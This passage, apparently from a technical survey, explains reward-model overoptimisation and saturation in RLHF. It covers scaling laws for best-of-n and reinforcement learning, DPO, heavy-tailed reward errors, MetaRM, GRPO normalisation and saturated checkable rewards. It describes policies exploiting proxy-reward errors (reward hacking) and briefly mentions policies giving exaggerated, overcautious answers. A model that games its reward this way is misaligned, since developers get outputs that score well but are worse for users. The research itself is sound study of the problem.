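With n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. If a policy nearly always gives the same answer to a prompt, picking the best of 1,000 samples hardly changes its behaviour, so the true divergence is close to zero. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that scores are continuous and no two responses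 tie.

Gold reward rose and then fell with both methods, but along different curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, and β is unrelated to the KL coefficient of the same name. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

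Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where gold reward is βd. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples per prompt (n) | KL in nats | Distance d | Gold reward if β were zero | Gold reward |
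|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With these values, sampling 22,000 responses per prompt would work no better than sampling six. At 24 million samples, the chosen responses would be no better on average than a single random one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They had less success predicting the proxy reward, which grew only roughly in proportion to d, so a straight line did not predict it well.

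"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that regressional error accounts for the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward, because it slows gains without reversing them. The paper attributes most of the decline, and therefore most of β, to extremal error, which arises as the policy moves away from the responses used to train the reward model. This is an interpretation of the curves, because the experiments did not separate the two mechanisms directly.

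### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. In the best-of-n experiments, both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α was nearly the same for every size and only β fell. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small drop in β can delay the peak a lot. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41.

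More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons gave a clear improvement, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

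A larger policy did not overoptimise sooner, though one might have expected it to find the reward model's mistakes faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at about the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes and thought neither policy was capable of adversarial strategies. They warned that their laws might break down for models that are, which is a reason for caution in applying them to the far more capable models of 2026.

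The KL penalty is meant partly to protect against a flawed score, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than early stopping. They ran most of their reinforcement learning without a penalty. When they added penalties of various sizes, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a larger penalty just made the policy stop sooner on the same curve. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

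Early stopping is still useful if the policy would otherwise pass the peak. But the developer has to know where the peak is, and the gold reward is unavailable in real training. Choosing the penalty therefore means guessing how far to trust the reward model. The developer can check this guess with fresh human evaluations at several points during training.

The KL divergence at the peak also depends on the method. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain and peaked at a much larger divergence, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for another. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy reward instead, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

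### Overoptimisation without conflicting values

The gold standard in these experiments is a single score that ranks every set of responses consistently, so the labels contain no preference cycles, disagreements between annotators or random choices. Gold reward still fell, so a reward model that copies its target imperfectly can be overoptimised even when the data contains no conflicting values.

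For the same reason, the experiments can't measure the harm from collapsing several values into one number. Any value that the 6-billion-parameter model doesn't account for is missing from the gold reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting doesn't capture this second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

One of the paper's examples shows how far a gold score can be from human judgment. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Picking the best of 10 samples gave the right answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Picking the best of 100 gave a muddled description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored at −0.34. Picking the best of 30,000 gave an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The smooth curves are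 averages over many prompts, and the gold score can rise and fall sharply on any one prompt, as it does here.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the e^(r/β) formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward, where β is again the KL coefficient. Solving that formula for r shows that any policy implies a reward:

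implied reward = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], plus a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid overoptimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs when a model is trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tested each method with seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged whether the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the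 win rate rose and then fell. With weak constraints, policies often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the results don't favour one formula over the other. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

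A reward model can mislead a policy when it scores unfamiliar responses, but DPO never scores new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute its overoptimisation to comparisons that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a dataset contains two responses to a prompt, and each beats the other once. The DPO loss is then lowest when the implied rewards of the two are equal. A policy that gives each response half the time reaches this minimum, but so does one that gives both a tiny, equal probability and nearly always gives a third response that no annotator ever saw. In a small simulated environment, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

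Among models of a given size, the implied reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons also had no discernible relationship with how often the policy's summaries won. Wang and colleagues describe overoptimisation in their survey as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL limit

A KL limit restricts how much more often a policy can produce rare responses, which helps only if extreme reward errors are rare enough. Kwa and colleagues distinguish light-tailed errors, which become exponentially rarer as they get larger, from heavy-tailed ones, which become rarer more slowly. Bell curves are light-tailed, while wealth and stock market returns are heavy-tailed.

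Suppose the reward model's errors on the starting policy's responses exceed t points with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. Only one response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. If a new policy produced such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, the average score would rise by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produced responses with errors above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 responses, the average score would again rise by about 15 points, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of more than 110 nats.

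Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed error, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, with no gain in gold reward. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". A KL penalty can't rule out such policies because it barely penalises them, although training may not find them. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, gold reward can grow without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

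Optimising the score can even reduce true quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the score's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than true quality, the score and true quality are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. With normally distributed errors, it finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for ordinary chatbot text roughly followed a bell curve. For random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores had a light-tailed distribution, but it was unclear whether the larger model's did. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have moved about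 13 nats from the starting policy and raised its average score by only about 0.02.

Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, so the features that mistakenly raise a response's score also make it worse. But they tested only two reward models and couldn't search all possible text, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's models might have had heavier tails. Capping the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it would also hide real differences between extreme outcomes. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

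### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, supply one:

largest attainable gain in gold reward ∝ √min{log M, K}

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL budget in nats. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If K is smaller, moving further from the starting policy can help. If log M is smaller, a larger KL budget brings no gain and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

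The law follows from a simple model in which each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant, and the starting policy picks among them without regard to reward. The developer chooses which pairs to compare before knowing anything about the rewards.

The proof that no policy can beat the law has two halves. The half about the KL budget uses a standard inequality, which limits how much the average of any quantity can change when a distribution moves by K nats. For any positive number t it gives

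gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This limit applies even to a developer who knows every gold reward exactly. Mroueh had already proved the same limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, and concluded that a better training algorithm could not overcome it.

The half about data starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields no gain on average. The policy therefore can't do better than choosing the best relevant response among the 2M, of which there are about 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives

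gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The logarithm arises because the best of many draws improves very slowly. A response in the top thousandth is about 3.1 standard deviations above average, and one in the top millionth is only about 4.8 above.

To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and gives their full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of up to e^K relevant responses from this set and returns the best one. Choosing one item from a group of e^K uses at most K nats. The best of e^K draws is about σ√(2K) above average, so the policy gains about that much until the group includes every relevant response that the developer ranked. For large M and K, this is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The same rule works with noisy labels if the policy ranks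 responses by the share of comparisons they win.

In this construction, gold reward never falls, because the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. Raising the proxy therefore raises the expected gold reward by the same amount, and a response gets an average score if the comparisons provide no information about it. Ordinary reward models lack this safeguard. They extrapolate from their training responses and can give an unfamiliar response a very high score. On this account, the law describes how much a developer could gain from the data, and overoptimisation is the additional loss from trusting the extrapolated scores.

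Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which also gives a single score, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They then repeated the test by reweighting the same responses to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning.

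The predicted form, a + b√(log M), explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels always followed the gold model, and about 95–96% when noise changed about a third of them. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. With noisy labels, the log M curve fit this proxy slightly better, but the predicted form fit the larger proxies better. The experiments therefore strongly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, and give weaker support for its exact form. They involved no human labels and no actual reinforcement learning.

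The practical consequence is that extra comparisons bring small returns. When data are the limit, going from 100,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 multiplies the attainable gain by

√(log 1,000,000 / log 100,000) = √(13.8 / 11.5) ≈ 1.10

Ten times as much labelling therefore increases the gain by only about 10%. Doubling the gain would take 10^20 comparisons, which is 100,000 to the fourth power. These figures treat every comparison as relevant to every prompt. If only 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the same tenfold increase raises the gain by about 15%, because the effective dataset is smaller and returns diminish less at small sizes. The percentages also assume that the gain is proportional to √(log M), but the fitted curves include a constant, a, that would change the percentages somewhat.

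The law applies to comparisons that a developer chooses in advance. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses may work better. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that repeated retraining reduced overoptimisation, though the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

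## Saturation: the reward model stops telling responses apart

Saturation occurs when the reward model can no longer distinguish the current policy's good responses from its better ones. It often occurs in the same training run as overoptimisation, which is a fall in the quality of the policy's responses, but either can happen alone. Researchers also use "saturation" loosely, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

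### Four meanings of saturation

Papers on RLHF apply the word, or close equivalents, to four things:

- Shrinking reward spread: the scores of different responses to the same prompt move closer together. Reward spread is the variance of those scores.
- Falling on-policy accuracy: the reward model ranks fewer pairs of the current policy's own responses correctly.
- A reward ceiling: every sampled response earns the maximum score.
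- A plateau: more data, computing power or training brings little further improvement.

A reward model can fail on spread without failing on accuracy, and vice versa. Suppose people would rate four responses to a prompt 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three reward models score them as follows.

| Reward model | Scores, in order of true quality | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunched | 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 | 6 of 6 | 0.0001 |
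| Scrambled | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3 of 6 | 1.25 |
| At its ceiling | 10, 10, 10, 10 | none | 0 |

The bunched scores are ideal for best-of-n sampling, which uses only their order. The scrambled scores are widely spread but uncorrelated with quality, so training on them would make large changes to the policy without improving its responses.

Overoptimisation can occur before the score levels off or reaches its maximum. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell. Reaching the maximum can be harmless, because a policy that solves an arithmetic problem on every attempt has nothing left to learn from it. Results can also level off for reasons unrelated to the reward model, such as gaps in the policy's knowledge.

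### Anthropic's results from 2022

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found early signs of saturation in their helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tested the reward model on held-out comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, and its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: differences between sophisticated responses take more ability to detect, the training data contained few excellent responses, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. They predicted diminishing returns from RLHF once a policy's scores were high enough.

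Even a flawless reward model would be less accurate on pairs with similar scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Raising the threshold leaves a larger share of close pairs, so part of the decline in accuracy comes from which pairs remain rather than from a weakness at high scores.

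A second result makes it less likely that a shortage of training examples explains the whole decline. Anthropic trained its final reward model on comparisons from every stage of the project, including comparisons between good responses, but the model still ranked good responses less accurately. It predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy for responses from the early models, 70% for responses selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67% for responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

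Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two reward models gave similar average scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher average scores, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to one half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust to this. Because the test compares average scores, it can detect overoptimisation but not a loss of ranking ability. It also misses any error that both reward models share.

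A score can saturate for one quality before another. In an earlier phase of the project, the policies' harmlessness scores reached the upper tail of the training data, while their helpfulness scores stayed well within the data's range. These policies gave exaggerated answers to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but little about what makes one safe answer better than another.

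### Why accuracy falls as responses converge

Ranking can get worse even if the reward model's errors stay the same size. Suppose each score equals the response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If q is the standard deviation of quality among the policy's responses, the correlation between score and quality is ρ = q / √(q² + 0.25), and

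share of pairs ranked correctly = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

As training removes the policy's worst responses and the rest become more alike, q falls.

| Standard deviation of quality | Variance of scores | Correlation of score and quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 56% |

The variance of the scores hardly changes between the last two rows because nearly all of it is error. A developer who monitored only this variance would think the scores still separated the responses.

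Misranking two nearly equal responses does little harm by itself, but it does more if the errors follow a pattern. A reward model that slightly overvalues length will rank the longer response higher more consistently as other differences disappear, and each update will make the policy's responses a little longer.

### MetaRM and the attempt to widen the gaps

In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured reward spread during training with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated the difference between the two scores. The variance of these differences shrank as training proceeded. For independently sampled responses, this variance is twice the average reward spread, so the spread shrank too.

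Dou and colleagues concluded that the reward model was failing to tell apart the responses of a policy that had changed. But the responses may have become more similar, in which case closer scores would be correct. This is plausible because RLHF tends to make a policy's output less varied, as Bai and colleagues noted when they deployed several versions of their policy at once to keep their data diverse. Testing which explanation is right would require new human comparisons of the later responses.

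MetaRM tries to restore the spread without new human labels. Each training step of the reward model has four parts:

1. Score several of the current policy's responses to the same prompts and measure the gaps between the scores.
2. Make a temporary change to the reward model's parameters that widens those gaps.
3. Calculate the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the original human comparisons, using the temporary parameters.
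4. Use the slope of that loss to update the original parameters.

According to Dou and colleagues, the reward model then learns more from old comparisons that also help separate the new responses. They repeated the process in rounds, adapting the reward model to the latest policy and then training the policy again. Human evaluators compared the result with the starting policy on 100 prompts per task. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy.

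| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

Ties were common, so a win rate below 50% can still mean that the trained policy won more often than it lost. The final drops of four to eight points could be due to chance with only 100 prompts, but GPT-4 also preferred the last round less often than the one before it on all three tasks. Dou and colleagues accept that the method has an upper limit and that finding it requires human or GPT-4 evaluation. The reward was still rising in the fourth round on dialogue, so the limit was not visible in the score.

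The main objection is that the method uses the absolute size of each gap and ignores its direction, so it can widen a gap that is wrong. If the reward model gives 3.0 to a good response and 2.9 to a better one, moving the scores to 3.2 and 2.7 counts as progress. In the paper, accuracy on held-out human comparisons stayed about the same, but those comparisons come from the old dataset and don't test the new gaps. The win rates suggest that many of the new gaps were useful. However, the paper plots one run of ordinary PPO beside four rounds of MetaRM, so some of the advantage over PPO may come from the extra rounds.

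A later method has a similar weakness. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) adds a learned correction to the reward and trains it partly to spread scores out. A second training term keeps preferred responses ahead of rejected ones, which protects the order within pairs in the training data but not within pairs people have never compared.

### On-policy accuracy in recent experiments

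Experiments with a gold reward model can directly measure a reward model's accuracy on new responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies, mostly with 1 to 3 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and follow instructions. It used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

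On the summarisation task, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses dropped towards 50%, the rate of guessing, as KL divergence grew. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward peaked at a divergence of around 100 and then collapsed. Saturation and overoptimisation therefore occurred together, without the proxy score levelling off. Smaller reward models lost accuracy faster. On the instruction-following task, training made both policies worse. The share of responses that beat a reference answer fell from 37.8% to 26.9% for the smaller policy and from 47.9% to 42.3% for the larger.

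The researchers also counted how often the proxy gave a response's advantage the wrong sign, so that training made a bad response more likely or a good one less likely. This error rate grew during training. They derived a simple test of which signs to distrust. Because the score is a weighted sum of features, a response's advantage equals the weights multiplied by the difference between its features and the group's average features. The smallest change in the weights that could reverse the sign is

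radius = |advantage| / distance between the response's features and the group average

A response that scores 0.02 above average, with features 2 units from the group's, has a radius of only 0.01, so a tiny error in the weights could push its score below average. When scores are close together but the texts still differ, many responses have small radii.

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, shrinks the advantages of responses with small radii and reverses them where the radii are smallest. It kept the proxy's accuracy at around 60%. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, 60% of summaries beat the human-written reference, compared with 21% after ordinary Dr.GRPO and 16% before training. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the two methods were nearly equal, at 91% and 90%. With a very weak KL penalty, the gold reward collapsed under both methods. The researchers chose each method's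 settings by its gold win rate, which a developer training on real human preferences could not do without new evaluations.

A reward model's accuracy on the starting policy's responses poorly predicts its accuracy at these later stages. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a fixed reward model can mislead a changed policy even with unlimited training data.

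But accuracy doesn't always decay. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The paper used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy found no way to inflate it. But in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the reward had little to distinguish and gave the policy almost no usable signal. The result shows that decay can be avoided in some settings, but it may not carry over to ordinary RLHF, because the run was short and correctness is easier to define than general quality.

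All these policies are far smaller than the leading assistants of 2026. A larger reward model may stay accurate for longer, but a larger policy's responses may differ in subtler ways.

### Why an accurate reward can train slowly

Low reward spread slows training even if every ranking is correct. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a lower limit on the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward:

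time ≥ constant × V^(−1/3)

Here V is the variance of the reward model's scores among the starting policy's responses, averaged over prompts. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs depend on its parameters. Cutting V to an eighth doubles the minimum time, and cutting V to a thousandth multiplies that time by ten. The limit applies to gains in gold reward as well as proxy reward.

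The proof starts with the gradient, which determines how training changes the policy's parameters. Each response contributes in proportion to how far its score is from the mean. For any distance c, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most V/c² of the responses score more than c from the mean. With scores between −1 and 1, those responses add at most 4LJ × V/c² to the size of the gradient, where L is the maximum response length and J measures the network's sensitivity to its parameters. The remaining responses add at most 2LJ × c. Choosing c = V^(1/3) gives

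size of gradient ≤ 6LJ × V^(1/3)

A small gradient wouldn't slow training for long if it could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues therefore also prove that the variance can increase by at most 24L²J² × V^(4/3) per unit of time. Integrating this bound shows that the variance can't rise sharply before a time proportional to V^(−1/3). Until then, the parameters stay close to where they started, so the policy's average reward can't change much under any reward function.

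This is only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. Razin and colleagues use a simplified type of policy to prove that accuracy doesn't guarantee it either. A reward model can rank every response correctly but make training arbitrarily slow by giving almost equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Another can raise the gold reward quickly by scoring one excellent response far above the rest, even if it ranks nearly every other pair wrongly. The less accurate model has this advantage only in gradual training. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

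The same argument explains why a reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for another. Suppose the reward model gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that produces that answer 20% of the time gets scores that vary widely, so it improves quickly. If a policy produces it only once in a million samples, it gets the same low score on almost every sample and improves slowly, even if it often gives a different, equally good answer.

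To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used a larger reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They built five proxies from different mixtures of comparisons between the starting policy's responses and comparisons between responses in an existing dataset. They also trained the policy on the gold reward itself and on a compressed version that kept the same ranking but narrowed the gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

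| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

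After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward functions. Among the five proxies, higher variance went with higher accuracy on the policy's responses, so those runs can't separate the two effects. The run with the compressed gold reward can, because that reward ranks everything correctly but raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did.

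Training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward for the first couple of passes, but with longer training the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Training on accurate rewards also reached a given level of gold reward with less KL divergence. When the researchers tried four public reward models on several policies, the best choice differed by policy, and the model with the widest spread of scores was too inaccurate to be the best for any of them.

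Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark score may therefore choose a poor one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested how well several measures of accuracy predict the increase in gold reward during training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts, and it correlated negatively with the increase.

### Squashed and bounded rewards

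Developers can change the spread by transforming the score. Bai and colleagues used the raw Bradley–Terry score as the reward but said there was "no good reason" to do so, and suggested that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might work better. One way to do that is to pass the score through the sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Raising the score from −1 to 0 then adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. The policy therefore gains far more reward from improving bad responses than good ones, which also weakens the incentive to pursue extreme scores.

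When the reward model saturates, good responses receive similar rewards. Razin and colleagues proved that this can make plain policy training very slow, even though the ranking of responses is unchanged.

Squashing the score can also change which policy scores highest. Suppose one policy always scores 5, while another scores 0 half the time and 12 the other half. The second has the higher raw average, 6 to 5, but its squashed average is 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the first. Whether the first policy is better depends on how much people dislike the bad responses, which Bradley–Terry scores don't measure.

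Within a group, GRPO largely cancels the effect of squashing. Without the sigmoid, scores of 5, 5.5 and 6 have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The sigmoid brings the three rewards within 0.005 of one another, but GRPO still gives them advantages of −1.31, 0.20 and 1.11.

### When normalisation amplifies noise

Razin and colleagues assume in their theorem that updates are proportional to the differences in score. GRPO divides those differences by the standard deviation of the scores, so the updates are no longer proportional to them. When scores are close together, training may therefore follow noise instead of slowing down. For example, scores of 4.01, 4.00, 3.99 and 4.00 give the same advantages as 6, 4, 2 and 4, although their standard deviation is 0.0071 rather than 1.41.

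Suppose these are the responses' true scores, and the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each. In the widely spaced group, the model would almost never reverse the best and worst responses. In the bunched group, it would reverse them 39% of the time, and the policy would still receive a full-strength update. In the last row of the table on converging responses, 96% of the variance in scores was error, so normalising those scores produces advantages of the usual size that are almost entirely noise.

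The small constant that prevents division by zero does little to reduce noisy advantages. According to *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), the default in one training framework is 0.000001, about 7,000 times smaller than the bunched group's standard deviation. Advantages start to shrink only in groups whose spread is so small that the constant dominates. Coarse rewards and an increasingly predictable policy make such groups more common, according to *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026). A learned reward model seldom gives two different texts exactly the same score, so its groups can stay in the noisy range for a long time.

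Normalisation also discards information when the reward is a sum. Suppose a response earns one point for passing each of two tests, and a group contains two responses. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all give the same pair of advantages, so passing both tests counts for no more than passing one. *GDPO* (2026) identifies this loss and notes that Dr.GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 leave out the division. Without the division, the bunched group's update is 200 times weaker than the other group's, so training slows where the scores contain little information. The rankings don't become more accurate, though. Ono and colleagues used Dr.GRPO, and their reward model's accuracy still fell towards chance.

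*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to discrete rewards and reports faster training and better performance. It cites Razin and colleagues' result as a reason to do this, because the noise raises the rewards' variance. The theorem doesn't support this explanation, because it concerns differences between responses, and noise that is independent of the response averages out of the unnormalised gradient. Any benefit must come from something else, such as the way noise interacts with GRPO's division or makes the policy explore more.

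### Reward ceilings with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest at p = 0.5. The table also gives the chance that a group of eight attempts contains no failures.

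| Success rate | Standard deviation of reward | Chance that all eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 43% |
| 95% | 0.22 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 92% |

When every response in a group succeeds, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty, if there is one, then affects the policy, and this pulls it back towards its starting point. A single failure is enough to produce a signal. With 15 successes and one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −3.87 and each success gets +0.26. But groups with a failure become rare as the policy improves.

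This ceiling differs from reward model saturation because the checker still grades every answer correctly. The signal disappears because the policy has mostly mastered the problem. The obvious solution is to collect harder problems, but that is expensive, and in 2026 several researchers looked for ways to keep training the policy on problems it has mostly mastered.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to continue from partway through its own failed attempts. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, first made 128 attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems. It never failed on 2,455 of them, and failed between one and seven times on another 2,147. For each of those 2,147 problems, they cut off one failed attempt at a point from which the policy still reached the right answer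 about half the time, and trained it to continue from there.

Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems reached 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty reached 44.0%. The model could thus still learn about as much from the solved problems as from new ones, but ordinary sampling rarely reached what was left to learn. A second round with fresh failures brought further gains. However, the policy became somewhat more likely to abandon reasoning that had started correctly.

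*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares many remedies on problems that a policy had solved in all eight attempts. The table shows average scores on eight reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| More random sampling | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions per group | 31.5 | 41.2 |
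| Added bonus for unusual solutions | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Three imaginary zero scores per group | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Added score from a reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |

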